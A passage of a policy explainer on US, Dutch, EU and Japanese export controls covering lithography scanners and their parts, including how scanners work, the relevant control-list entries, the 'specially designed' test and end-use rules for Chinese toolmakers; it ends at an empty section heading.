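# Export controls on the parts of chipmaking machines: does restricting only dual-use parts close the gap in lithography supply?

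## Lithography machines, their parts and the ways China obtains them

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. Almost all lithography scanners, the machines that do the printing, come from the Netherlands and Japan. Dutch and Japanese firms held more than 99 percent of the world market in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a 2023 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now restrict sales of the most advanced scanners to China, but their rules for the parts inside the machines are much less uniform. Some parts need government permission for sale to any Chinese buyer, some need it only if the buyer is on a list, and many can be sold freely. In November 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on chipmaking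 tools and their subcomponents, and on whether the trade in parts undoes the restrictions on machines.

Scanners matter to AI policy because they limit how many AI chips China can make. Training and running large AI models takes enormous numbers of advanced processors, and a chip factory (a "fab") cannot produce them without the right equipment. Equipment makes up 70–80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS expects China's 2026 output of AI chips to be only 1–2 percent of US companies' output. Chinese chips are also weaker. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony at the House hearing, Chris McGuire (2025) put the best Chinese AI chip at a fifth of the processing power of the best American one. He expected the figure to fall to 4 percent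 by the end of 2027, though that forecast compares two companies' published plans, not finished products.

In an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres name memory chips and packaging (the assembly of several chips into one module) as constraints alongside lithography. But they consider the printing of logic chips, or processors, the most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to replicate.

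### How a scanner prints

A scanner is essentially a projector, as explained in *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market. Light passes through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, called a mask or reticle. A set of lenses or mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other equipment etches the pattern into the material and lays down a new film before the wafer returns to the scanner for its next layer. A finished chip has dozens of layers, each of which must line up precisely with the one below.

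How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on a short formula, which ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* sets out:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25. A chipmaker with k1 close to that limit therefore needs a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture to print smaller features.

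The main types of scanner differ in wavelength and numerical aperture. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use laser light of 248 or 193 nanometres. A "dry" machine has only air between the lens and the wafer, so its numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. With 193 nm light, the formula then gives a floor of about 48 nm. DUV immersion machines use the same 193 nm light but keep a thin layer of water under the lens, which raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, and lowers the floor to about 36 nm. The smallest feature ASML reports in practice is 38 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines have smaller apertures, of 0.33 or 0.55, but their 13.5 nm wavelength is so short that the floor drops to about 10 or 6 nm.

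| Type | Wavelength | Smallest feature in one exposure | Rough price | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride) | 248 nm | 80 nm | under half the price of a dry 193 nm machine | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Dry DUV (argon fluoride) | 193 nm | above 48 nm | €25 million | ASML, Nikon |
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 38 nm | €55–80 million | ASML (about 90 percent of shipments), Nikon |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 6–10 nm in theory | $150–400 million | ASML only |

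The DUV prices are rough averages. ASML's *Financial performance* gives system sales of €24.5 billion for 2025. The investment research firm Zacks attributes 42 percent of that to immersion machines and 2 percent to dry 193 nm machines. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* lists 133 immersion and 20 dry 193 nm machines in the twelve months to June 2025. That works out to about €77 million per immersion machine and €25 million per dry machine. The American Enterprise Institute values about 90 immersion machines that went to China in 2024 at $5–7 billion, or $55–78 million each. This is reasonably consistent with the €77 million average, since most of those machines were an older model.

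### Multi-patterning, or how to do without EUV

On these figures an immersion machine should be useless for the most advanced chips, whose densest lines lie closer together than 38 nm features allow. It is not useless, because a chipmaker can expose the same layer more than once. Engineers split a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones, put each on its own mask, and print them in turn, so that the second set of lines falls into the gaps that the first set left. The industry calls this multi-patterning. With it SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced and sold chips of the "7 nm" class in 2022 without a single EUV machine. (The "7 nm" is the name of a technology generation and no longer measures anything on the chip.)

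Using repeated exposures on immersion machines instead of EUV takes more time and produces more defective chips. A modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese fab spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, does with EUV. Each extra exposure also requires another mask and more processing, and increases the risk of printing part of the pattern in the wrong place.

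That last problem is called overlay error, the distance by which one printed pattern misses the pattern it should line up with. In René Raaijmakers's *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*, a 2021 article in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, an ASML engineer explains why this matters. If two layers do not line up, their features have less contact area, which raises resistance and makes the chip run slower and use more power. Splitting one layer into several exposures requires even tighter alignment. The overlay error of ASML's immersion machines fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm and then to 1 nm in the model the article describes. An older or badly maintained scanner is therefore a bigger problem for a multi-patterning fab than for a fab making simple chips.

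Analysts disagree about how far the method can go. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's next process, at 5 nm, costs 40–50 percent more than TSMC's comparable one. The yield, meaning the share of chips that work, could be as low as one in five. McGuire doubted in late 2025 whether China could make 5 nm chips at all without EUV, and expected very low yields if it did. An ordinary commercial chipmaker would not use the method on these terms, but Chinese firms do because they cannot buy EUV machines and are willing to absorb the cost. The EUV ban has made advanced chips expensive for China to produce but not impossible, and the ones it can still make depend on immersion scanners.

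### Inside the machine

About 80 percent of ASML's bill of materials comes from outside suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, and the company has about 5,100 suppliers. Many components come from a single source. The exporters relevant to controls on parts therefore include many firms in Germany, Japan, the United States and elsewhere, most of which have never sold a scanner.

The **light source** of an advanced DUV scanner is a laser that runs on argon and fluorine. An electrical discharge forces the two gases, which do not normally combine, into short-lived molecules that give off light at 193 nm as they break up. According to McGuire, the pulses must be regular to within a few trillionths of a second. Two firms supply these lasers for ASML's machines, Cymer in California, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. For the NXT:2050i, the immersion model that Raaijmakers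 describes, both delivered an extra module that stretches each pulse, which makes the light less grainy and the printed lines smoother. An EUV source works very differently. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, the machine shoots droplets of molten tin, 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, into a chamber at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that emits the light, 50,000 times a second.

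The **optics** sit between the laser and the wafer, in two groups. The illuminator shapes the beam before it reaches the mask, and the projection optics carry the image from the mask to the wafer. In the best DUV machines, the projection system is over 1.2 metres tall, weighs more than a tonne and contains dozens of lens elements, each of which must be within a nanometre of its correct position. ASML explains that the light heats the glass and distorts the image, so thousands of small actuators shift and tilt the elements to compensate. EUV optics have to be mirrors in a vacuum, because glass would absorb the light. Each mirror has more than 100 layers and is so smooth that if it were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall.

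The optics have the most concentrated supply of any part of ASML's machines. Under an exclusive arrangement, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and the collectors that gather EUV light. Its capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. ASML tells its investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss could not deliver for a prolonged period.

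The **stages** carry the wafer and the mask. A scanner exposes the pattern gradually, sweeping the mask through a narrow slit of light while the wafer moves in the opposite direction. Because the mask pattern is larger than its printed image, the mask has to travel farther and faster than the wafer. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* gives accelerations of 5 g for the wafer and 15 g for the mask, synchronised to the nanometre and the nanosecond, without vibration. The machine has two wafer tables, held in the air by magnets, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Raaijmakers names the Dutch engineering group VDL and Japan's Kyocera as suppliers for the wafer stage of the NXT:2050i, VDL again for the robot that loads the wafers, and Berliner Glas for the table on which the wafer lies. ASML's own factory in Wilton, Connecticut, makes the mask stage.

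Only immersion machines have an **immersion hood**, the unit that holds a film of water between the last lens and the fast-moving wafer below. The water must stay clean and free of bubbles and leave no droplets behind, or the chip will have defects. ASML redesigned the hood for the NXT:2050i to reduce these defects, and a company called AAE produces it.

A lithography machine cannot work without **position sensors**. Before each exposure, one sensor maps the height of the wafer's surface, which can vary by as much as 1,000 nm, and another locates marks from earlier layers to measure how the wafer has stretched or warped. During the exposure, encoders track the stages against reference grids on a very stable frame that also holds the lens. According to ASML, they take about 20,000 readings a second, accurate to about 60 picometres, which is less than the size of a silicon atom. More measurements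 improve overlay but take time. One advance in the NXT:2050i was that it could read 55 marks per wafer at 295 wafers an hour, while its predecessor read 28 at 275. Raaijmakers names no outside supplier for these sensors.

A scanner also needs **control software**, which customs officers cannot see. ASML writes this software itself. *Taking Control to the Extreme*, a 2011 trade article in Control Design, reports that ASML also designs most of the control hardware in-house because the machine's control loops have to interact. For instance, an error in the wafer stage's movement is passed to the mask stage, which corrects for it. The software can also compensate for physical faults. ASML found that as the mask accelerates, air pressure bends the thin film protecting it, which displaces the image by 0.5–1 nm. According to Raaijmakers, the scanner now runs a model that predicts the bending and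 corrects for it to within 0.1–0.2 nm. A firm that acquired every physical part of a scanner would still have to develop this software.

Some parts are much harder to replace than others. Even ASML has only one supplier for the highest-grade optics, while the laser has two suppliers, each under a different government. McGuire points out that toolmakers often design their equipment to accept competing subcomponents from several vendors. Where they do, an American ban on its own mostly moves the order to Japan, an effect trade specialists call backfilling.

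### Lists, licences and named buyers

A dual-use item is a product with both civilian and military uses, which describes most advanced electronics. Governments keep control lists with a technical description of each such item. A company whose product fits a description needs a licence, or official permission, to export it to the destinations that the rule covers. This requirement becomes a ban in practice when officials start from a "presumption of denial".

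Governments can also require a licence because of who the customer is. The US Entity List names organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to which American exporters may not ship without a licence, even if the product is on no control list. A third basis for requiring a licence is the end use. The CSIS paper gives the example of SMIC after the American rules of 2022. Its factories for 14 nm chips faced a presumption of denial on all equipment from the United States, while its factories for 28 nm chips could still buy "node-agnostic" equipment, which works for both old and new chips.

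Controls on whole machines came in stages. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to stop EUV exports to China, and in 2020 it put SMIC on the Entity List. In October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for eleven types of advanced equipment to any buyer in China, and for all equipment to fabs making logic chips at 16 nm or finer. The most important machines, the scanners, come from Dutch and Japanese firms, so controlling them was left to other governments. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding, whose text they have not published. Japan and the Netherlands then introduced licence requirements that covered the more advanced DUV immersion machines. Washington tightened its rules in 2023 and again in December 2024, when it extended them to foreign-made equipment containing American content or technology.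 It exempted 33 countries from that extension, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government widened its controls on immersion machines in September 2024. In November 2025 the European Union added several of the Dutch controls to its common list. As a result, ASML notes, immersion scanners now need a licence to leave the EU from any member state.

### What still gets through

There are three ways for lithography capability to reach a Chinese chipmaker, and the controls try to close all of them.

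China can buy whole machines, and this has been by far its main route. According to McGuire, Chinese purchases of ASML's immersion scanners rose from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022 to about 90 in 2024, or 70 percent of all that ASML shipped that year. Most of these purchases were legal. The American Enterprise Institute blames the slow start of the Dutch controls, which gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile, and rules that depend on who the buyer is and what it declares. A scanner sold for 28 nm production can print 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. Buyers can also be hard to identify. McGuire lists fabs with ties to Huawei that are not on the Entity List but stand across the street from fabs that are.

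China can keep its existing machines working. A DUV immersion scanner needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's staff often provide it on site in China. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep running its DUV scanners without ASML's help. The United States forbids its citizens and companies to service equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, but its allies mostly do not.

Chinese chipmakers can also buy from Chinese toolmakers that build scanners with foreign parts. The best known is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the US government put on the Entity List in December 2022. CSIS expected SMEE to struggle with reduced access to foreign light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. The US has since added most other Chinese makers of chip equipment to the list. But the list binds Japanese and European suppliers only where US law covers their products,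 and as of late 2025 their own governments had not placed comparable restrictions on sales to these toolmakers. Those governments controlled only components specially designed for machines already under countrywide control.

The gap in lithography supply is the capability that still reaches Chinese chipmakers despite the controls, whether as whole machines, as spare parts and service, or as parts for Chinese-built machines. Specialists disagree about how much of it consists of parts. The American Enterprise Institute wants to restrict whole machines first and says restrictions on components can follow in later legislation, because assembling a scanner from separately bought components is much harder than buying one. McGuire would restrict both at once, using American law to cut every Chinese toolmaker off from allied components, listed or not. He argues that Chinese toolmakers' purchases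 of these components have already significantly weakened the US controls. Both want the allies to stop servicing the advanced machines that China already has.

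## When a part counts as a dual-use item

"Dual-use" has a loose meaning and a legal one, and people arguing about scanner parts often switch between them. In the loose sense, a part is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses, which is true of almost every part of a scanner, including the cables. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that writes American export rules, treats the term as informal because its regulations also cover purely commercial goods. EU law likewise recognises dual-use goods that appear on no list.

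A part that is dual-use in the loose sense does not necessarily need an export licence. Apart from rules about particular buyers and end uses, it needs one only if an entry on a government's control list describes it. A lens with obvious military uses can therefore be exported to China without a licence if no entry covers it. People who propose restricting "only dual-use parts", rather than all subcomponents, usually mean the listed parts.

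### How governments build their lists

Most of the lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of sensitive goods and technologies, which its 42 member governments agree on and then each write into their own law. The arrangement succeeded COCOM, the committee that coordinated Western export restrictions during the Cold War and disbanded in 1994. Every member, including Russia, must consent to new entries, which helps explain why the United States, the Netherlands and Japan introduced their recent lithography controls outside the arrangement.

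The EU puts the Wassenaar entries into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, which applies in every member state. The European Commission can amend the annex, and Article 9 lets a member state add items of its own for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government used this power to write a national list of chipmaking equipment, which took effect in September 2023. The original list, published in the Staatscourant (the Dutch government gazette) as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), already covered specially designed parts and accessories as well as machines. A year later the government added older lithography machines, telling the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it now considered them relevant to advanced chips too.

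In November 2025 the EU took over part of the Dutch list. The new division appears in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The entry for the best immersion scanners moved to the EU list, Annex I, as 3B501.f.1.b and now applies to exporters throughout the EU. The entry for the older ones stayed on the Dutch national list as 3B801.f.6. The division affects parts because many of ASML's suppliers are outside the Netherlands. A German company that ships a part for one of the older scanners directly to China has to check the EU list and Germany's own additions, but a Dutch national entry does not automatically apply to it.

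Japan keeps a separate control list under its foreign exchange and trade law and added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to it in July 2023. Its controls on parts covered only those specially designed for a controlled machine, a limit that McGuire described for all the allies in late 2025.

The American Commerce Control List has ten categories. Category 3 is electronics, and the letter B stands for equipment used in testing, inspection and production. The Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) of a chipmaking machine therefore begins with 3B. The EU uses the same basic numbering, so the American and European 3B001 entries share an origin, but they no longer cover the same items.

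### The entries for lithography

As of August 2026, *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists scanners under three entries. The strictest, 3B001, covers any scanner whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV. It also covers scanners with longer wavelengths if they can print features of 45 nm or less and have an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less.

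Both the American entry and the Dutch list in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) require exporters to calculate the smallest feature with the standard resolution formula, with k1 fixed at its minimum of 0.25. For 193 nm light, the 45 nm limit then corresponds to a numerical aperture of about 1.07. All dry scanners fall below that, while an immersion scanner at 1.35 always meets the condition. The formula does not account for multi-patterning, so the repeated exposures that let SMIC make 7 nm chips do not change the classification of the scanner it used.

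The lists then sort immersion scanners by dedicated chuck overlay, the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern to one that the same machine printed earlier. Immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better fall under 3B001, and those between 1.50 and 2.40 nm fall under 3B993, an entry that the US government added in December 2024. Less accurate ones fall under 3B991, together with dry scanners. ASML's immersion machines of 2010 had an overlay error of 3 nm, which would put them in 3B991 if that figure refers to the same measure.

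| Entry | Lithography equipment covered | What the heading adds to the machine | Reason for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001 (US) | EUV scanners; immersion scanners with overlay of 1.50 nm or less | specially designed components and accessories | national security, regional stability, anti-terrorism |
| 3B993 (US) | immersion scanners with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | specially designed components and accessories | regional stability, anti-terrorism |
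| 3B994 (US) | none | specially designed components and accessories | regional stability, anti-terrorism |
| 3B991 (US) | nearly all other scanners | specially designed parts, components and accessories | anti-terrorism only |
| 3B801 (Netherlands) | immersion scanners with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | specially designed parts and accessories | public security |

The reason for control determines which destinations need a licence. Exporting 3B001 scanners to China, or transferring them within China, requires one. For 3B993, the list also refers exporters to separate rules on named buyers and end uses. The anti-terrorism controls on 3B991 apply to countries such as North Korea but do not require a licence for China, so a 3B991 classification alone has little effect on trade with China. The US government created 3B994 at the same time as 3B993, but it covers ion implanters and measuring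 tools and does not directly affect scanners.

All four American headings in the table cover both the machine and things made for it. 3B001, for example, includes "'specially designed' 'components' and 'accessories' therefor". Other entries cover only the machine. 3B903 covers a type of electron microscope for imaging chips and 3B904 covers equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures, but neither heading mentions components. A component made for one of those machines is not listed unless another entry describes it.

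The American list also names a few lithography items that are not whole scanners. One paragraph of 3B001 covers upgrades that improve both the resolution and the overlay of an immersion scanner, bringing the overlay to 1.5 nm or less. A paragraph of 3B993 does the same for overlay up to 2.4 nm, and another covers anything designed to raise the hourly output of a listed scanner by more than 1 percent. The Dutch list has a nearly identical paragraph on output. 3B001 also names EUV masks, the blanks they are made from, and pellicles, the thin films that protect a mask. But none of the 3B entries names a projection lens, a wafer stage, an immersion hood or the laser of a DUV scanner. These entries therefore cover the most important subcomponents of a scanner only if they are "specially designed" for a machine that the entries list.

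A product that no entry describes may still be under US jurisdiction, in which case it is classed as EAR99, named after the Export Administration Regulations. For example, entry 3B991 in the eCFR expressly excludes contact aligners, simple lithography machines that hold the mask against the wafer, so these are EAR99 unless another entry covers them. An EAR99 product can still need a licence because of its buyer or intended use. However, EAR99 products, like most products in 3B991, usually don't need one for an ordinary sale to an unlisted Chinese company.

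### The "specially designed" test

A part's classification usually depends on whether it is "specially designed." The current American definition of that term took effect in October 2013. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describes it as a "catch-and-release" test, in which a broad rule first catches a part and a set of exceptions may then release it.

A product can be caught by either of two tests. The first, mainly for whole machines and materials, is whether development gave the product properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the performance levels" in the entry. The second is much wider and catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with something the list describes. When a heading refers to components in general, BIS advises exporters to skip to the second test.

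A caught part escapes if it meets any one of six conditions:

1. The government has already ruled that it is EAR99 or belongs in an entry that does not use the words "specially designed". For a new ruling of this kind, the Commerce, Defense and State departments must all agree.
2. It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder. The material and the machine it goes into do not matter.
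3. It has the same function, performance, form and fit as a part used in some other product, provided that product is or was in production and is either unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.
4. Its maker developed it for listed products and also for products that are unlisted or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.
5. Its maker developed it as a general-purpose product, with no particular machine or type of machine in mind.
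6. Its maker developed it for EAR99 products, alone or together with products listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.

The third condition depends on how the part is used now. A part developed for a restricted machine can lose its restricted status once the same part is in an ordinary product in production. The last three conditions depend on why the part was developed, and the maker can use them only with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. If those documents exist, it does not matter who the first customer was or which market later became the largest.

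The third condition allows a small amount of redesign. BIS gives the example of a fuel pump from a civilian aircraft. If a manufacturer reshapes the pump only to fit a military aircraft, the new pump is still "equivalent" and meets the condition. If the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so the pump can work at higher pressure, its performance has changed and it no longer meets the condition.

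The Dutch list uses the same phrase but does not spell out a test like this, and it takes its definitions from the EU annex. It covers *onderdelen*, a Dutch word that can mean either parts or components. American law distinguishes between the two. According to BIS, a part is a single piece that cannot normally be taken apart without damage, while a component is an assembly of parts. Since 3B001 refers only to components and accessories, the difference could affect what it covers.

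### Four hard cases

The bureau can always rule on an individual part, but the test as worded is fairly clear for some parts and awkward for others.

For example, a projection lens made only for an immersion scanner with an overlay of 1.4 nm would need a licence for China. The scanner is in 3B001, and the lens meets the test because it is a component for use in that scanner. None of the exceptions applies, since the lens is not a fastener, it has no other use, and its maker developed it for one machine. The answer is less certain if the supplier ships a single glass element instead of a mounted lens assembly. An unmounted element looks like a "part". The heading of 3B001 does not mention parts, and 3B991 covers them only for equipment outside the stricter entries, so a literal reading puts the bare element in neither entry. It would then be EAR99 unless another entry on the list describes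 it by its own properties. It would be surprising if the US government intended this, and a careful exporter would ask for a ruling.

A similar lens for a dry scanner has a different status, even if it comes from the same factory and is almost as hard to make. The dry scanner is in 3B991, so its lens is too, and this listing does not by itself require a licence for export to China. The same applies to a lens made for an immersion scanner with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm. Such a lens matches no entry on the Dutch national list.

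One lens could fit both kinds of immersion scanner. Overlay depends on the stages, sensors and software as well as the optics, so a manufacturer could improve it from 3 nm to 1.4 nm without changing the lens. The lens would then also be used in the 3 nm machine, which is listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, and the third exception would remove it from 3B001 even if the buyer wanted it for the better scanner. The exception would not apply to a lens shared between a 1.4 nm machine and a 2 nm machine, because the 2 nm machine falls under 3B993, which is not controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. It also would not apply to a lens polished more accurately than the one in the old machine, because its performance would be different.

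General-purpose vacuum pumps are an easier case because many laboratories and factories need a vacuum, as EUV scanners do. If the maker has documents showing that it developed the pump for no particular kind of machine, the fifth exception releases it. Without those documents, the third exception may still release it if the same pump is used in an EAR99 product. The pump is then EAR99 itself, unless another entry on the list describes it by its own specifications. BIS cites one such entry for valves, 2A226, which covers those above a certain size with a bellows seal and particular metals on the inside, regardless of what machine they go into. But a pump maker that redesigned its product to meet the demands of an EUV scanner could lose both exceptions.

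The hardest case is a part designed to a Chinese toolmaker's order. Suppose an American company develops a wafer stage for a new Chinese immersion scanner. 3B001 is not limited to Western machines, so if the scanner reached an overlay of 1.50 nm, it would meet the description and the stage would be specially designed for it. A supplier that knows the scanner is meant to reach that overlay should probably classify the stage as specially designed for a 3B001 machine.

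The scanner is still in development, so it has no established overlay figure, and its first versions will probably perform worse than their designers hope. If the overlay is above 2.40 nm, the machine belongs in 3B991, and so does a stage made for it. The stage's supplier also depends on what the toolmaker discloses. If the toolmaker gives it a modest overlay target, or only the stage's dimensions and accelerations, the supplier has little basis for a stricter classification.

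A part that starts in the lower class can also stay there. Suppose the toolmaker puts a first scanner with an overlay of 3 nm into production, then improves the sensors and software until a second model reaches 1.4 nm. If both models use the same stage, the third exception applies, as it did to the shared lens, and additional stages for the better model stay out of 3B001. The entry on upgrades does not clearly solve this problem, because it covers only products that improve resolution as well as overlay. In the official formula, resolution depends only on wavelength and aperture, and a better stage can't change either of them.

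Of the four parts, the list reliably covers only the lens made for a restricted scanner. The pump usually isn't covered because it is an ordinary product. The stage for the Chinese machine is left out because of a flaw in the rules, which classify a part by the performance of the finished scanner even though a toolmaker has to buy parts before it has one. This approach works reasonably well for ASML's parts, which mostly go into known models with known specifications, but poorly for a country trying to build its first competitive machine. The American company in the example might still need a licence if its customer were on the Entity List, as SMEE is, but that requirement would depend on who the customer is, not on the stage.

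### Should the lists be longer?

There are good reasons to keep control lists narrow. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that it always defines its controls as precisely as possible, so that companies know which technical parameters require a licence. The controls apply to products, not to particular firms. According to the explanation of the April 2025 list in Staatscourant, very few companies in the Netherlands export the newly controlled equipment, and the rules affect a small share of what those companies sell. Requiring a licence for every subcomponent would reach much further, because ASML alone has thousands of suppliers, many of which also sell to laboratories, hospitals and makers of ordinary machinery.

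American officials make a similar case. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the chip controls as calibrated to affect advanced production without much harm to global commercial supply chains. It also quotes the statute behind the controls, under which effective administration "requires a clear understanding both inside and outside the U.S. Government" of what they cover. But when the government proposed its definition of "specially designed" in 2012, the exporter ION, which supplied seismic survey equipment, warned that it would tighten controls on items already on the list.

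A short list is also easier to enforce in one respect, because officials can compare a scanner's overlay with a numerical limit and a court can decide whether an exporter broke the rule. If every spring and washer needed a licence, officials would spend much of their time on harmless shipments. The US government accepts this point for the simplest parts, which is why it makes an exception for fasteners.

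But the rules are clear mostly for whole machines. A customs officer cannot determine a scanner's overlay by inspecting a lens. To find out whether the lens is a listed part, the officer would need to know which machine it is for, whether another machine uses the same lens, and perhaps what its maker wrote down years earlier. The supplier holds most of that information and also has an interest in the sale. BIS concedes that calibrated controls tend to be more complex than broad ones. A rule covering all parts for chipmaking machines would make some of these questions unnecessary, although officials would still have to establish that a general-purpose pump was going into such a machine.

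The same 2024 rule describes controls on chipmaking equipment and related parts as central to limiting China's advanced production, and notes that Beijing is funding its own toolmakers. That aim is hard to reconcile with a list that may control a stage for an unfinished Chinese scanner less strictly than a stage for an old ASML model. A government could fix part of this and still keep its lists precise if it defined the most important subcomponents by their own performance, as 2A226 already does for valves. An entry for wafer stages above a certain acceleration and accuracy would apply whether the scanner was Dutch or Chinese, finished or not. It would be difficult to set the thresholds low enough to affect a Chinese toolmaker but high enough to exclude ordinary industrial machinery, and to revise them as Chinese designs change.

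## From listed parts to all subcomponents

Control lists, end uses, named buyers and countrywide rules can all bring a part under control, so someone who proposes "controlling subcomponents" could mean at least five different things:

1. **Listed parts only.** An exporter needs a licence if the control list describes the part and the entry applies to the destination. The buyer and the use do not matter.
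2. **Listed parts for a named end use.** An exporter needs a licence for any part on the list if it is for a particular purpose, such as building chipmaking machines in China. This includes parts whose entries would not otherwise require a licence for China.
3. **Every item to a named buyer.** An exporter needs a licence for anything it sells to an organisation that the government has named, including screws and office furniture.
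4. **Chokepoint parts countrywide.** An exporter needs a licence to sell a part to anyone in China if China cannot make it in comparable quality and volume and few countries supply it.
5. **All parts countrywide.** An exporter needs a licence to sell any part of a chipmaking machine, listed or not, to anyone in China.

The first four rules overlap, but each misses shipments that another would cover. A rule on named buyers covers a screw sold to SMEE, the Chinese scanner maker, but not a projection lens sold to a front company that no government has named. A chokepoint rule covers the lens but not the screw.

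The two countrywide rules on unlisted parts are harder to define than they look. In a February 2026 letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China*, members of Congress described chokepoints as "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously". That definition omits how many other countries sell the part, though a Chinese buyer could turn to any of them. A bill called the MATCH Act would enact a version of the chokepoint rule.

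A rule on "all parts" could cover everything that can go into a chipmaking machine. An American supplier would then need a licence to sell a vacuum pump to a dairy in Sichuan. Or the rule could cover only the parts that are going into such a machine. That would be much less disruptive, but it would in effect be an end-use control without a list.

### The American rule on parts for toolmakers

US law already combines the first three approaches, through the control list, an end-use control for toolmaking and the Entity List. The toolmaking control is in section 744.23 of the export regulations. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (October 2023) gave the section roughly its present form and revised the first chip-equipment controls of 2022.

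The text of the section, in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, dates from February 2025. Its toolmaking clause, paragraph (a)(4), requires a licence for a direct shipment when three conditions hold:

- The item is "subject to the EAR and specified on the CCL". In other words, it is under US export jurisdiction and some entry on the American control list describes it.
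- It is going to, or changing hands within, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The exporter knows that it is for the development or production of chipmaking equipment, or components for such equipment, in one of eight entries. They include 3B001, 3B991, 3B993 and 3B994, which between them cover nearly all scanners.

The clause does not cover EAR99 parts, because no entry describes them and they therefore cannot meet the first condition. An American company needs no licence under this clause to sell a Chinese toolmaker an EAR99 vacuum pump, even if it knows the pump is for a scanner.

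The control on parts for toolmaking in China covers many parts that are on the list but otherwise easy to sell. An item in 3B991, for example, normally needs no licence for China, but because 3B991 is an entry on the list, the item does need one when it is for toolmaking there.

This largely solves the problem of the wafer stage for an unfinished Chinese scanner. The stage can be classified under 3B991, and an American supplier that knows what it is for then needs a licence even if the customer is not on the Entity List. The weakness in the list remains only if an exception in the "specially designed" test releases the stage and no other entry describes it. The stage would then be EAR99, and the toolmaking clause would not apply.

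The same section treats chip factories more strictly. If a fab in China produces advanced chips, paragraph (a)(2)(i) requires a licence for "any items subject to the EAR" used in development or production there, including EAR99 items. The rule therefore covers a fastener for a machine in SMIC's 7 nm fab, but not the same fastener for an unlisted company that builds such machines. If the exporter does not know whether a fab makes advanced chips, the rule covers only equipment, materials, software and technology listed in the electronics category.

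BIS may have had a practical reason for the difference. An advanced fab is a single large site that officials can identify, while toolmaking is spread across many suppliers and subcontractors, some of which also make other products. A rule covering every item used in toolmaking would affect far more companies.

BIS can still require a licence for an EAR99 part in individual cases. Under paragraph (b), it can notify a company that a particular shipment of any item under US jurisdiction needs a licence because of the risk that the item will end up in toolmaking. Officials can therefore stop a shipment of unlisted encoders if they hear about it in time, but a supplier that has not been notified does not have to apply for a licence.

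The clause also covers some indirect shipments. A listed laser can need a licence if an American company sends it to a third country, where a second company builds it into a module for a Chinese toolmaker's scanner. The toolmaker can be working outside China, as long as it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

Officials usually refuse licences to supply Chinese toolmakers because they start from a presumption of denial. The main exception is that they judge an application case by case if a foreign-made item does the same job and is not subject to the licence requirement. An American laser maker could argue that a refusal would only give the order to a Japanese competitor. Because Western toolmakers also buy parts in China, the rule refers exporters to a temporary general licence for Chinese factories that make less restricted parts at the direction of American or allied companies.

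BIS has changed its chip controls again since then, most recently on November 19, 2026. The main changes described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern AI chips, the data centres that rent them to Chinese companies, and chip foundries. None of these changes extends the toolmaking clause to EAR99 parts.

### What the Entity List adds

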